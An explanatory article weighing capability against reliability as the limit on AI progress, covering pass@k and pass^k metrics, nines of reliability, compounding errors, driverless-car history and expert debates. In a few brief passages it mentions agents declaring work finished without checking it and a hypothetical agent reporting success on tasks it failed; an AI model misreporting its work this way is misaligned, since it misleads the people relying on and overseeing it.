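# Capability versus reliability as the bottleneck in AI progress

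## What capability, reliability and a bottleneck are

An AI system's capability is what it can do at its best. It is capable of a task if it succeeds at least sometimes under good conditions. Reliability is how dependably the system does what it can do. A reliable system gives the same result when a task is repeated or when the request or surroundings change slightly. Its failures are predictable and do limited harm.

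Current systems often solve a task once and fail at it on the next attempt, partly by chance. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by picking each fragment at random, with some fragments more probable than others. Developers can switch off most of that randomness, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists sources of variation that remain, such as rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is.

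People who build and study AI systems disagree about whether limited capability or limited reliability holds back AI progress more. The bottleneck is the factor whose improvement would add most to the output in question if the other factors stayed fixed.

### Agents and benchmarks

Most of the argument concerns agents, which are AI models that use tools (such as a web browser, a database or a command line) over many steps to complete a task. The software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act is called the scaffold. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, points out that testing an agent tests the model and scaffold together, so either can cause a poor score.

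A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service for a shop and an airline. A second language model plays the customer, who in one task asks to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. When the conversation ends, software compares the shop's database with the one correct end state and checks that the agent gave the customer the figures they needed. The usual headline number is accuracy, or pass@1, which is the share of tasks an agent completes on a single attempt.

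### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose two agents attempt a benchmark of 100 tasks. Agent A solves the same 80 tasks every time and fails the other 20. Agent B has an independent 0.8 probability of solving each task on each attempt. Both have 80% accuracy. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) observes that well-known tests of coding and web-browsing agents report results from single attempts. Such a test could not distinguish A from B.

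Two other measures separate them. The first, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts at the same task; pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed. For a task that the agent solves with probability *p*, and with independent attempts,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

and the benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks. For A, *p* is 1 on 80 tasks and 0 on 20, so both measures stay at 80% however large k gets. For B over four attempts, pass@4 is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%, while pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or 41%. A lacks capability on 20 tasks. B lacks reliability on all of them.

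Programmers used pass@k for code generation, where automatic tests can find the one working program among many failures. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for jobs like customer service, where each customer gets one attempt and expects it to work. In their 2024 results, GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on one attempt but only about 25% on all eight attempts.

Raising an agent's overall accuracy to the power k gives the correct pass^k only for an agent like B. Anthropic's example, in which a 75% success rate falls to 42% over three trials, is right for such an agent. An agent like A with 75% accuracy would still pass all three trials on 75% of its tasks. Real agents fall between A and B. GPT-4o would have scored 2% over eight attempts if it had been like B, but it scored 25%, so it must have found some tasks much easier than others.

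Testers with only a few runs per task need one more precaution. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the standard estimates are

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k \approx \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which count how many ways of picking k of the recorded runs yield only successes, or at least one. Say B solves a task in four runs out of five. There are five ways to pick four of those runs and only one of them is free of failures, so the estimate of pass^4 is 20%. Plugging 4/5 straight into *p*⁴ looks simpler, but done on every task it would give B a pass^4 of about 52% on average instead of the true 41%. For pass@k the same shortcut errs the other way: *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes it as a consistent underestimate.

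*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested 13 models four times each on 618 tasks in simulated phone and office apps. With no obstacles in the way, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92.5% of tasks on one attempt, 96.1% at least once in four, and roughly 87% all four times. The much weaker Qwen3.5 122B solved 33.1% on one attempt, 64.9% at least once, and about 8% all four times. Sol looks far steadier, but tasks never solved in four attempts account for 52% of each model's failures (3.9 of 7.5 percentage points for Sol and 35.1 of 66.9 for Qwen). This share tends to overstate the role of capability, since an agent with a one-in-five chance of solving a task will fail all four attempts 41% of the time.

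The same agent can also lack reliability on some tasks and capability on others. On a group of 48 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash got 26 right at least once in three attempts and 15 right all three times. On another group of 18, it got none right in any attempt. More consistency would help with the first group but not the second.

### Where the words slip

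"Succeeds at least sometimes" needs a lower limit, or guessing would count. A program that picks at random among four answers has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts, without using any knowledge of the subject. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) deals with this by requiring the chance of success to stay above a set margin. At the other extreme, Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails a task in all 100 attempts, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken.

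Papers also use these terms differently, and some of the disagreement in this field is only about words. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures capability as average single-attempt success. By that measure A and B are equally capable, and a rise in "capability" may include much of what others would call reliability. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) uses the terms "aptitude" and "unreliability" instead. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by pass@1 to separate consistency from accuracy. Over four attempts, A would score 1 and B would score 0.51.

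The phrase "under good conditions" also affects how failures are classified. Lia and Roy Dipta repeated their tasks with four everyday hazards in the apps, including a message from an acquaintance asking for something the user did not want. Sol's score fell to 29.5% on one attempt and 44.0% on the best of four. They count a task that the model no longer solves on any attempt as lost capability. Under the definitions here, that loss is mainly one of reliability, because Sol could do most of these tasks without the hazards, given the same instruction and tools.

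### The four parts of reliability

Engineers have long defined a system's reliability as its chance of doing its job for a set length of time, in conditions stated beforehand, without breaking down. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition cannot yet apply to AI agents, because nobody can list in advance the requests and web pages an agent will encounter, and it is unclear what counts as failure when an agent reaches the right result by an unsafe route. They instead use four concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and illustrate each with an ordinary office mishap.

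Consistency, the aspect of reliability that pass^k measures, means behaving the same way under identical conditions. An airline's agent is inconsistent if it approves the same refund request three times and refuses it twice. Robustness means continuing to work when conditions change in ways that should not matter. A booking agent is not robust if it handles "departing Friday morning" correctly but books the wrong flight when another user writes "leaving on Friday AM".

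Predictability is a system's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail. Suppose a code-reviewing agent attaches 90% confidence to its warnings, but only 55% of them prove right. The agent is poorly calibrated, because its stated confidence does not match its success rate. Suppose its confidence is then corrected to match that rate on average, but it still gives every warning roughly the same confidence. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to its successes than to its failures, so programmers still can't tell which warnings to ignore.

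Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, to mean limiting the damage when a system fails at legitimate work. Of two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks, the one that sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder is safer than the one that has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

Agent B does badly on consistency by construction. Agent A is perfectly consistent but could do badly on everything else, for example by reporting success on all 20 tasks it fails. Its consistency is most useful to an owner who knows which 20 tasks not to give it. For an unfamiliar 101st task, the owner has to rely on the agent's own signals, and therefore on its predictability. More consistency is not always better, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless.

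### Nines, and how errors compound

Engineers measure dependability in nines. A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. For an agent that handles 1,000 requests a day, two nines mean ten failures a day, and five nines mean one failure in a hundred days. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that unsupervised, high-stakes work needs three to five nines. They expect each nine to be about as hard to reach as the one before.

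Extra nines of reliability matter more as tasks get longer. If a task has *n* steps that each succeed with probability *s*, and a single error makes the whole task fail, the task succeeds with probability *s*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

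Adding a nine to an agent's per-step reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, lets it complete a task ten times as long with about the same odds. The table also shows that capability and reliability can be hard to tell apart. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would need about 38,000 attempts, on average, to get through 100 steps once. Anyone watching would conclude that it cannot do the task, even though it can do every step.

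All of this assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one, but neither is generally true of real agents. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine errors in ten. Its effective error rate is then 0.1%, and it finishes a 100-step task 90% of the time instead of 37%. Errors concentrated in a few hard tasks also do less damage than the formula predicts, because the other tasks are free of errors. But Anthropic notes that an agent's mistakes can propagate. A wrong entry early on can cause errors in every later step, in which case the formula overestimates the success rate. The main evidence on how far real agents depart from the formula is the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes at a stated success rate.

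### Who checks the work

How reliable a system must be depends largely on whether a person reviews its output before it takes effect, as happens in augmentation but not in automation. Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants have been widely adopted despite their imperfect reliability because programmers read the suggestions and reject the bad ones. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, they note, may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same distinction in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good* (2024), arguing that a system that is right 90% of the time is capable of the task, but that a travel agent that books the correct destination only nine times in ten will lose its customers.

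The bottleneck also depends on who or what checks the results. If the owner needs every task to come out right four times in a row with nobody watching, perfect consistency would raise B from 41% to 100%, but it would not help A, which cannot do 20 of the tasks. If the owner instead has an automatic test that recognises a correct result, and enough money for four attempts at each task, B reaches 99.8%. Its inconsistency then hardly matters, although B itself has not changed. A stays at 80%, and more attempts would not help it.

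The claim that "reliability is the bottleneck" is incomplete unless the output is specified. It also requires some idea of which improvements are achievable, because ten more solvable tasks and one more nine of reliability can't be measured in the same unit. Once a bottleneck is widened, the limit moves elsewhere, perhaps to something outside the model, such as the price of the test.

### Three meanings of progress

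"Progress" can mean what models can do at all. By this definition, a single success is often enough. For example, if a proof-checking program accepts a mathematical proof, the proof is valid no matter how many earlier attempts failed. The relevant measure is pass@k, and reliability matters mainly because errors compound in long tasks.

AI progress can also mean what AI systems do unattended in the economy. In that sense, pass^k, the nines and the severity of the remaining failures all matter. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the gap between capability and reliability could be one reason, though not the only one, why agents have not yet had rapid effects on the labour market. They call their findings tentative.

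AI progress can also mean how fast AI systems speed up AI research, and here the bottleneck depends on the task. When an experiment takes few resources and returns a clear score, researchers can let an agent like B try many ideas and keep the few that work. Reliability matters more when an error could slip into a result and misdirect months of later work. Capability may be the limit in choosing a worthwhile problem, which an agent may be unable to do well on any attempt. The bottleneck may therefore differ among the three meanings of progress, and people who seem to contradict each other are sometimes talking about different ones.

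Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability lags behind capability and will remain a barrier to deployment unless developers treat it as a goal separate from accuracy. In their view, today's agents are too much like B, and a higher average score alone will not make them fit to run unsupervised.

Others hold that capability is the bottleneck, because current models fail every attempt at the work that would matter most, as A does with its 20 tasks. They expect dependability to follow as models improve, since an agent that never fails is consistent by definition.

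Others think the bottleneck is the effort needed to check an agent's output, how quickly organisations adopt the agent and how well it learns on the job, rather than its score. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss one version of this view, in which agents have to encounter failures in real use to learn from them, but people may be reluctant to be the test subjects.

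## The case that reliability is the bottleneck

People who see reliability as the bottleneck mostly have unattended work in mind. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. AI systems can already do a great deal of valuable work at least some of the time.
2. Nobody can safely leave that work to them until they succeed dependably.
3. Dependability improves slowly, and a more capable model does not bring it automatically.
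4. So the growth of dependability sets the pace at which AI takes over unattended work.

The conclusion that reliability is the bottleneck also assumes that no other factor, such as firms' willingness to reorganise around the systems, changes even more slowly. It doesn't extend to work like mathematical proof, where one checked success is enough. The argument depends mostly on the claim that reliability improves slowly. If each new generation of models cut failures tenfold, reliability would stop being the bottleneck within a few years.

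### Three to five nines

Rabanser and colleagues call for three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%) in unsupervised, high-stakes work. At that level, failures are so rare that an owner can tolerate any kind, even unpredictable ones. They "don't think LLM-based agents are on track to reach such a threshold".

An agent below the threshold can still do the job if it flags most of its errors for someone to check. Suppose an agent pays 10,000 invoices a month with 99% accuracy, so 100 payments are wrong. It marks 300 payments as doubtful, including 95 of the 100 errors. A clerk who checks those 300 lets only five bad payments through, which raises the success rate to 99.95% even though the agent is no more accurate. If its warnings were worthless, the clerk would have to check all 10,000. Predictability was the weakest of the four parts of reliability in their tests, which is one reason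 they think owners will need several nines of reliability.

If, as they expect, each nine is about as hard to gain as the last, much of the progress will be hard to see. An agent that starts at 90% reliability and gains a nine every two years would reach 99.9% after four years and 99.999% after eight. The second four years would cut failures a hundredfold but add less than a tenth of a percentage point, which would be invisible on a chart of percentages.

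Rabanser and colleagues give three reasons why they could be wrong. First, choosing dimensions and metrics takes judgement, though they fixed the list before running any experiments so that their suspicion that progress was slow could not influence it. Second, accuracy might rise so high that it no longer matters how agents fail in the remaining cases, though they doubt it will. Third, reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve fast. A linear extrapolation of their data reaches 100% reliability in about three years.

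The straight line is hard to believe near 100%. If an agent needed a year to go from 90% to 99%, the same line would carry it from 99% to 99.9% in about five weeks. The alternative is that each additional nine takes equal effort. Progress needn't be slow even then, because a developer who doubles its effort every year will gain each nine sooner than the one before. Rabanser and colleagues expect equal difficulty but say that time will tell. Support for it has to come from elsewhere, mainly from what is known about computing power and from the history of driverless cars.

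### What the benchmarks leave out

Many well-informed people expect rapid automation, which is odd if reliability lags this far behind. *AI's Reliability Gap*, a June 2026 essay in the online magazine Arachne, attributes this to the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where looking is easiest. Researchers have mostly built the benchmarks that are easiest to build, using isolated, well-defined tasks with answers that a program can check. Developers can also train models on such tasks most easily, because the check doubles as a training signal, so scores rise fastest on the kinds of tasks that researchers test most. The benchmarks largely omit ambiguous requests, unwritten office knowledge, coordination with colleagues and steady performance over many repetitions.

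The essay's main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmark scores into one number per model. If a model has been tested on a benchmark in several settings, the index uses the highest score, because Epoch designed it to "capture the upper end of each model's capabilities". None of its benchmarks report pass^k. The essay calls for a companion index of reliability, and Rabanser and colleagues plan one.

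"Peak performance" can mislead here, because the index shows average performance in the best setup that testers have tried. Most of the scores that go into it are averages over single attempts, so one lucky run in ten does not count as a success. If developers took an agent that solves each task 80% of the time and made it succeed every time, its score would rise. The essay is right that the index does not show whether failures are predictable or harmful, but it overstates how cleanly the index separates capability from reliability.

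Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of AI companies, made a related complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026. He criticised a chart from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, after a new point on it set off alarm online. The chart shows models' time horizons on software tasks at a 50% success rate. "Not 100 or 99 or even 90", Marcus wrote of that rate in a post on the same chart. He called reliability "the key problem with GenAI" and said that the chart did not address it at all.

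### What another nine costs in computing power

In much of engineering, reliability is easy to improve. If a program gives the right yes-or-no answer two times in three, running it repeatedly and taking the majority answer shrinks the chance of error exponentially with the number of runs. Once the error is small, each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, takes about 40 more runs. Communication engineers use a similar method to send messages dependably through noisy channels.

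An argument from 2023 contrasts this with neural networks, the technology inside language models. When developers scale up a network, its error has so far fallen only as a power of the computing *C* that they spend, with an exponent below one:

$$\text{error} \propto C^{-\alpha} \qquad\text{so one more nine needs}\qquad 10^{1/\alpha}\ \text{times the compute}$$

The answer depends heavily on α. The values below are illustrative and do not come from measurements of agents.

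| Exponent α | Compute for one more nine | Compute for two more nines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.3 | about 2,000 times | about 5 million times |
| 0.1 | 10 billion times | 10²⁰ times |

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes a fixed number of extra runs with voting, whereas scaling multiplies the total compute needed. The conclusion of the 2023 argument was that models would do things 10 or 100 times more impressive before they did the tasks of that time with 99.9% reliability.

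How long this takes depends on how fast computing grows. *AI's Reliability Gap* estimates that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, has grown roughly tenfold a year since 2022. At that rate and an exponent of 0.3, adding a nine takes a little over three years, and going from 90% to 99.9% takes almost seven. If growth slowed to threefold a year, a single nine would take seven years. According to the essay, growth is likely to slow somewhat, because spending on data centres is outrunning the cash that large technology firms generate and because electricity is short.

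The weakest step in the argument is the one from a network's error to an agent's failures. The best-established scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, and an agent's failure rate on a real task need not follow the same curve. The power law also applies only to making models bigger with everything else unchanged, and developers can use computing power in other ways. A model that could detect which of its steps were doubtful could use extra computation on those, much as people reach high reliability by consulting each other and double-checking what matters.

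One of those other ways is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores a model's attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. The essay argues that the gains from this method hold for mathematics and code but largely disappear elsewhere. Many office tasks have no clear test of success, and even when one exists, users often want different correct results. Businesses also change, so expensive training can be out of date before it recovers its cost. The essay notes that a clever person learns a new task in hours or days, while retraining a model may take months.

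The essay describes its forecast as "impossible to do with any real confidence", and one part has not held up well. It relied on the US government's suspension of access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which it expected to slow later models, but by November testers were running Fable 5.2 in ShellBench, a new benchmark of everyday personal tasks. The ShellBench results still fit the essay's broader claim. Even the top scorer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*.

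### Two frontiers

Because each additional nine of reliability is hard to achieve, the most impressive thing a system can do with 90% reliability may advance faster than the most impressive thing it can do with 99.9% reliability. Demonstrations show the first kind of ability, and the people staging them can also pick tasks the system happens to do well. People who judge AI by demonstrations will then overestimate both how far it has progressed toward working unattended and how fast it is progressing.

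The simple model of compounding errors shows how wide this gap could be. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of error in every minute of work and never recovers from one. If it completes ten-hour tasks 90% of the time, it can be 99.9% reliable only on tasks of about six minutes. Halving its error rate doubles both task lengths, so they grow at the same percentage rate while the gap between them in hours widens.

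The 99.9% frontier will fall behind in percentage terms as well only if rare failures have different causes from common ones, which is plausible. A programmer who takes a tool from 90% to 99% may do it by fixing one or two frequent faults, but the last 1% is often a long list of odd cases that each need separate work. Whether language models behave like this is an empirical question. One of the few records of how much work the odd cases take comes from a long driverless-car programme.

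### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025, he described progress in fields like self-driving as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". He guessed that the team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla.

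Karpathy traces the first demonstrations of self-driving to the 1980s. In 1986 Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself on roads. In about 2014 he took a faultless ride around Palo Alto in a car from Waymo, now Alphabet's robotaxi company, and thought the technology was very close.

Such a ride proves little, because a car that failed on one trip in ten would still complete it without a mistake nine times out of ten. Patel put human drivers at about one mistake every 400,000 miles, or one in 40,000 ten-mile trips, which is between four and five nines of reliability. To show with 95% confidence that a car matches that rate, its developers would need about 120,000 trips in a row without a mistake. Each extra nine multiplies that number by ten, even if it takes no more work to achieve than the one before.

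Twelve years after Karpathy's ride, Waymo runs a large service. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, and by the end of October 2026 it was operating in 15 US cities, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 at the start of September, when service opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

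Karpathy's 2025 remark that deployments were "pretty minimal" is now out of date, but his doubts about the economics still apply. Hubbard finds that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. That division also includes other businesses, and a company that is expanding quickly would lose money anyway, so the figures don't show what a mature service would earn. Karpathy also said that remote staff help the cars more than passengers might think, though he said he did not know the details of Waymo's system.

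His rule is more optimistic than the power law, because each nine takes the same amount of work rather than a fixed multiple of the computing needed for the previous one. The work in his rule is done by engineers who find and patch rare failures, while the power law covers computing spent on a larger model. Predicting a date from either one requires a guess about how fast that input will grow.

Patel raised a more basic objection, suggesting that much of the long wait went into giving cars basic perception and enough common sense to handle the unfamiliar, such as a person waving traffic down the road. Language models and related models that read images already have much of that, so moving them into a new kind of job might be more like opening a driverless service in another city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was not fully persuaded, because he thinks current models still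 have many gaps and do not generalise automatically. One perfect ride in Palo Alto shows only that a car could handle that route on that day. A car that cannot interpret a waving pedestrian lacks a capability, and the unknown share of the twelve years spent on things that cars in 2014 could not do at all is not evidence of how slowly nines of reliability accumulate.

### When mistakes are cheap

The most common reply to the driving analogy is that crashes kill people, while most office errors cost little and can be corrected. Unattended use saves money when the failure rate times the cost of a failure is less than the saving per task. If an agent saves $5 on each task and a mistake costs $50 to repair, it breaks even at 90% success. If a mistake costs $50,000, it needs 99.99%. Each tenfold rise in the cost of a mistake adds another nine to the required success rate.

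On this view, the three-to-five-nines figure applies to a minority of jobs, and Rabanser and colleagues restrict it to high-stakes work. However, a job's difficulty does not determine whether it needs such reliability. An analysis in Fortune (2026) points out that simple clerical work, such as putting each form in the right pile, has to be right every time. Language models can do parts of more complicated jobs where a reasonably good result is enough, but somebody still has to monitor and check them.

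Karpathy replied to Patel that software, like driving, demands high reliability. A hobbyist's code can fail harmlessly, but a mistake in a production system might expose the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people, and he called the possible damage "almost unbounded". Even if an agent makes catastrophic mistakes as rarely per unit of work as a driver does, it will make them more often, because it writes code all day and gets through seven years' worth of work in much less than seven years.

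ShellBench contains both kinds of mistake. UA.News reports that in one task agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases, and a customer can often get such money back. In another, they failed in 18.6% of attempts to recognise and conceal a confidential token for a bank upload. Nobody can make a leaked token secret again, although its owner can replace it if they notice in time. Reversing a mistake depends on somebody noticing it, and the $50 repair bill in the break-even rule leaves out the cost of looking for mistakes. The reply therefore succeeds for work where errors are cheap to fix and easy to notice, but when cheap errors are hard to notice, whoever has to find them bears the cost.

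### Marcus's version in late 2026

Marcus, who had earlier disputed charts, now wants a recall. After a press report in October about an incident with Anthropic's agents, Marcus (2026) wrote in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* that current agents "simply cannot be trusted" and that companies should withdraw them until they can fix them, "just like a car with defective brakes". This is a stronger claim than the one about nines. An unreliable agent with low capability mostly wastes its owner's time, but a highly capable one can do serious harm when it goes wrong. By this reasoning, owners should demand more reliability with each gain in capability. Incidents show that severe failures happen, but estimating how often would also require a count of the runs that went well.

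Marcus also argues that larger models will not close the gap. In a November interview recounted in Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he said that neural networks alone have never been enough, and that since late 2023 companies have surrounded theirs with conventional programming while telling the public that they are simply building bigger models. He has argued for such hybrids for more than twenty years. The columnist, who builds these systems for firms, recalls that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps in a row would lose track of the task, declaring work finished without checking anything and forgetting the middle of long jobs.

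The column's main evidence is the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which the company accidentally published in March 2026. The code ran to more than 500,000 lines, and researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs an instruction and the program carries it out. That is weak evidence about where the agent's reliability comes from, since permissions, menus and error messages take up many lines in any large program. But it fits Marcus's view that companies are getting reliability from outside the model. If they are, reliable systems will arrive about as fast as engineers can write and test the surrounding software for each kind of job, and a bigger model will speed this up only where it makes some of that software unnecessary.

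## The case that capability is the bottleneck

People who see capability as the bottleneck expect most reliability to come from the model itself, whereas if Marcus is right, engineers have to build it around the model, one kind of job at a time. They think an agent that succeeds at a job only some of the time is missing particular skills, and that most of its failures will disappear once it has them. They also point to valuable work that no agent can yet do at all, where more consistency wouldn't help.

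### Noticing mistakes is a skill

In April 2025 the magazine Asterisk published an exchange between Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of the reliability study. Both thought agents failed too often, but they disagreed about why.

Cotra worried about a "false narrative" in which models are already excellent and developers only have the slow work of making them more reliable left to do. In her view, models were superhuman at some specific tasks, such as coding, but worse than people at two general skills, noticing and correcting their own errors and learning from a few examples. She argued that once models match people at these skills, developers might not need to collect huge amounts of data to remove the remaining failures.

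People use the first of these skills constantly. A bookkeeper who mistypes one entry in a hundred can still produce correct accounts, because the totals fail to match and she goes back to look. If an agent makes an error on a fraction *e* of its steps and repairs a fraction *r* of those errors in time, the error rate that matters is

$$e_{\text{left}} = e\,(1-r)$$

Repairing nine errors in ten is therefore worth a whole nine of reliability.

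Current agents put little effort into catching their own mistakes. *OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, has 108 computer tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim through an outdated web portal. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, look up employee details in an old report, respond to an email that arrives midway and changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The agents tested clicked, typed and coded competently, but they failed because they forgot constraints, missed new messages, guessed instead of asking, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their budget on finding and repairing errors.

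OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists self-checking as one of the model's improvements over earlier models. Yet GPT-5.5 completed only 13% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps, according to the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page. It either stopped early or used the extra steps without finding what it had missed.

The formula also shows why a repair skill might not be enough. To gain another nine of reliability, an agent that repairs 90% of its errors has to repair 99%, and the errors it still misses are probably the hardest to notice. The march of nines could then continue, with the agent having to get better at noticing errors instead of avoiding them.

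Part of the disagreement is about words. Rabanser and colleagues call the ability to recognise a likely failure "predictability" and count it as part of reliability, whereas Cotra counts it as a capability. Whatever the label, she predicts that if error-noticing is one general skill, a model that acquires it will become more dependable at invoices, flight bookings and legal work all at once. If a model has to learn separately what a mistake looks like in each job, its reliability will have to be improved one job at a time.

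### The slow, expensive agent

Cotra proposed testing whether a small team of engineers could build an agent reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding, even if triple-checking everything made it too slow and expensive to sell. Success would suggest that the necessary ability already exists and only the price has to fall. Narayanan said such an agent would be "super convincing", because he didn't expect cost barriers to last long. But when Cotra asked what would happen if somebody tried it at the time, he said he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power could solve reliability without new innovations.

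Narayanan also accepted that the gap between capability and reliability could close quickly. He thought a long delay was most likely, though "not logically required".

Much of their disagreement is about where models can learn the missing skills. Cotra thinks AI companies are counting on transfer, in which a model that has practised on games, code and simulations needs little experience of the real job. Practice of this kind is easy to repeat many times. As an illustration, she suggested that 10 million rounds of video games might cut the real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. Narayanan expects much of the learning to happen inside real organisations. He agreed that strong transfer from games, or very realistic simulations, would be evidence against his view.

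Cotra also asked Narayanan whether his thinking would shift if a general personal assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026 that could send emails and book flights well enough for him to want to use it. He said it would significantly change his evaluation. Agents were inconsistent on ShellBench's everyday tasks in November 2026, which suggests that such an assistant has not quite arrived.

### What happens near 100%

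Another argument for capability relies only on arithmetic. An agent that succeeds at every task on every attempt is perfectly consistent, and an agent slightly below 100% has little room to be inconsistent. With independent attempts, pass^k always lies between two limits:

$$(\text{accuracy})^k \;\le\; \text{pass}^{\wedge}k \;\le\; \text{accuracy}$$

Pass^k is at its upper limit for Agent A, which always succeeds or always fails at a given task, and at its lower limit for Agent B, which has the same chance of success on every task. Making some of B's tasks easier and others harder by the same amount would raise its pass^k, because B would gain more repeat successes on the easier tasks than it would lose on the harder ones.

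| Accuracy | Lowest possible pass^10 | Highest possible pass^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 80% | 11% | 80% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99.9% |

If an agent is 80% accurate, its owner knows very little about how often it will succeed ten times in a row on the same task. An agent that is 99% accurate will do so on at least 90% of tasks, however inconsistent it is.

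Agents have improved a lot on some kinds of work. The original OSWorld, released in 2024, consists of computer tasks that take a person about two minutes each. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page gives the best model's success rate at launch as 12.24%, compared with over 72% for people. By August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on a repaired version of the benchmark, and the top entry, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, had reached 90.2%.

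These scores are averages over single attempts, but we can still infer something about consistency from them. An agent with 12% accuracy can have an even or better chance of success on at most a quarter of the tasks, while one with 86% accuracy must have a better than even chance on at least 72% of them. So agents now usually succeed at many tasks that they used to fail most of the time.

Mathematics has changed similarly. In late 2024, no leading model could solve 2% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of expert-level problems, according to a summary on downes.ca. By the end of 2025, AI systems were solving problems that only top human experts were thought able to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page for a later set of open problems.

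Flawed tests complicate this evidence. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld tasks contain errors serious enough to invalidate them, a typical rate for benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. Agents were significantly more accurate on the remaining 26. They also looked better calibrated, since a wrong answer key makes justified confidence look like overconfidence. Some apparent unreliability therefore comes from faulty marking, which helps the case for capability, although removing the bad tasks did not reliably improve consistency.

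The errors also weaken the arithmetic argument, which only has much force at about 99% accuracy. A benchmark with one invalid task in ten can't show whether an agent has reached that accuracy. At Fable 5's 86%, pass^10 could be anywhere from 22% to 86%. Some of the rise in OSWorld scores since 2024 may come from repairs to its tasks.

### Work that no system does

Consistency doesn't help with a task that an agent never completes. The clearest example comes from *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which tested five AI models on a benchmark of 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on two of the 68 (3%).

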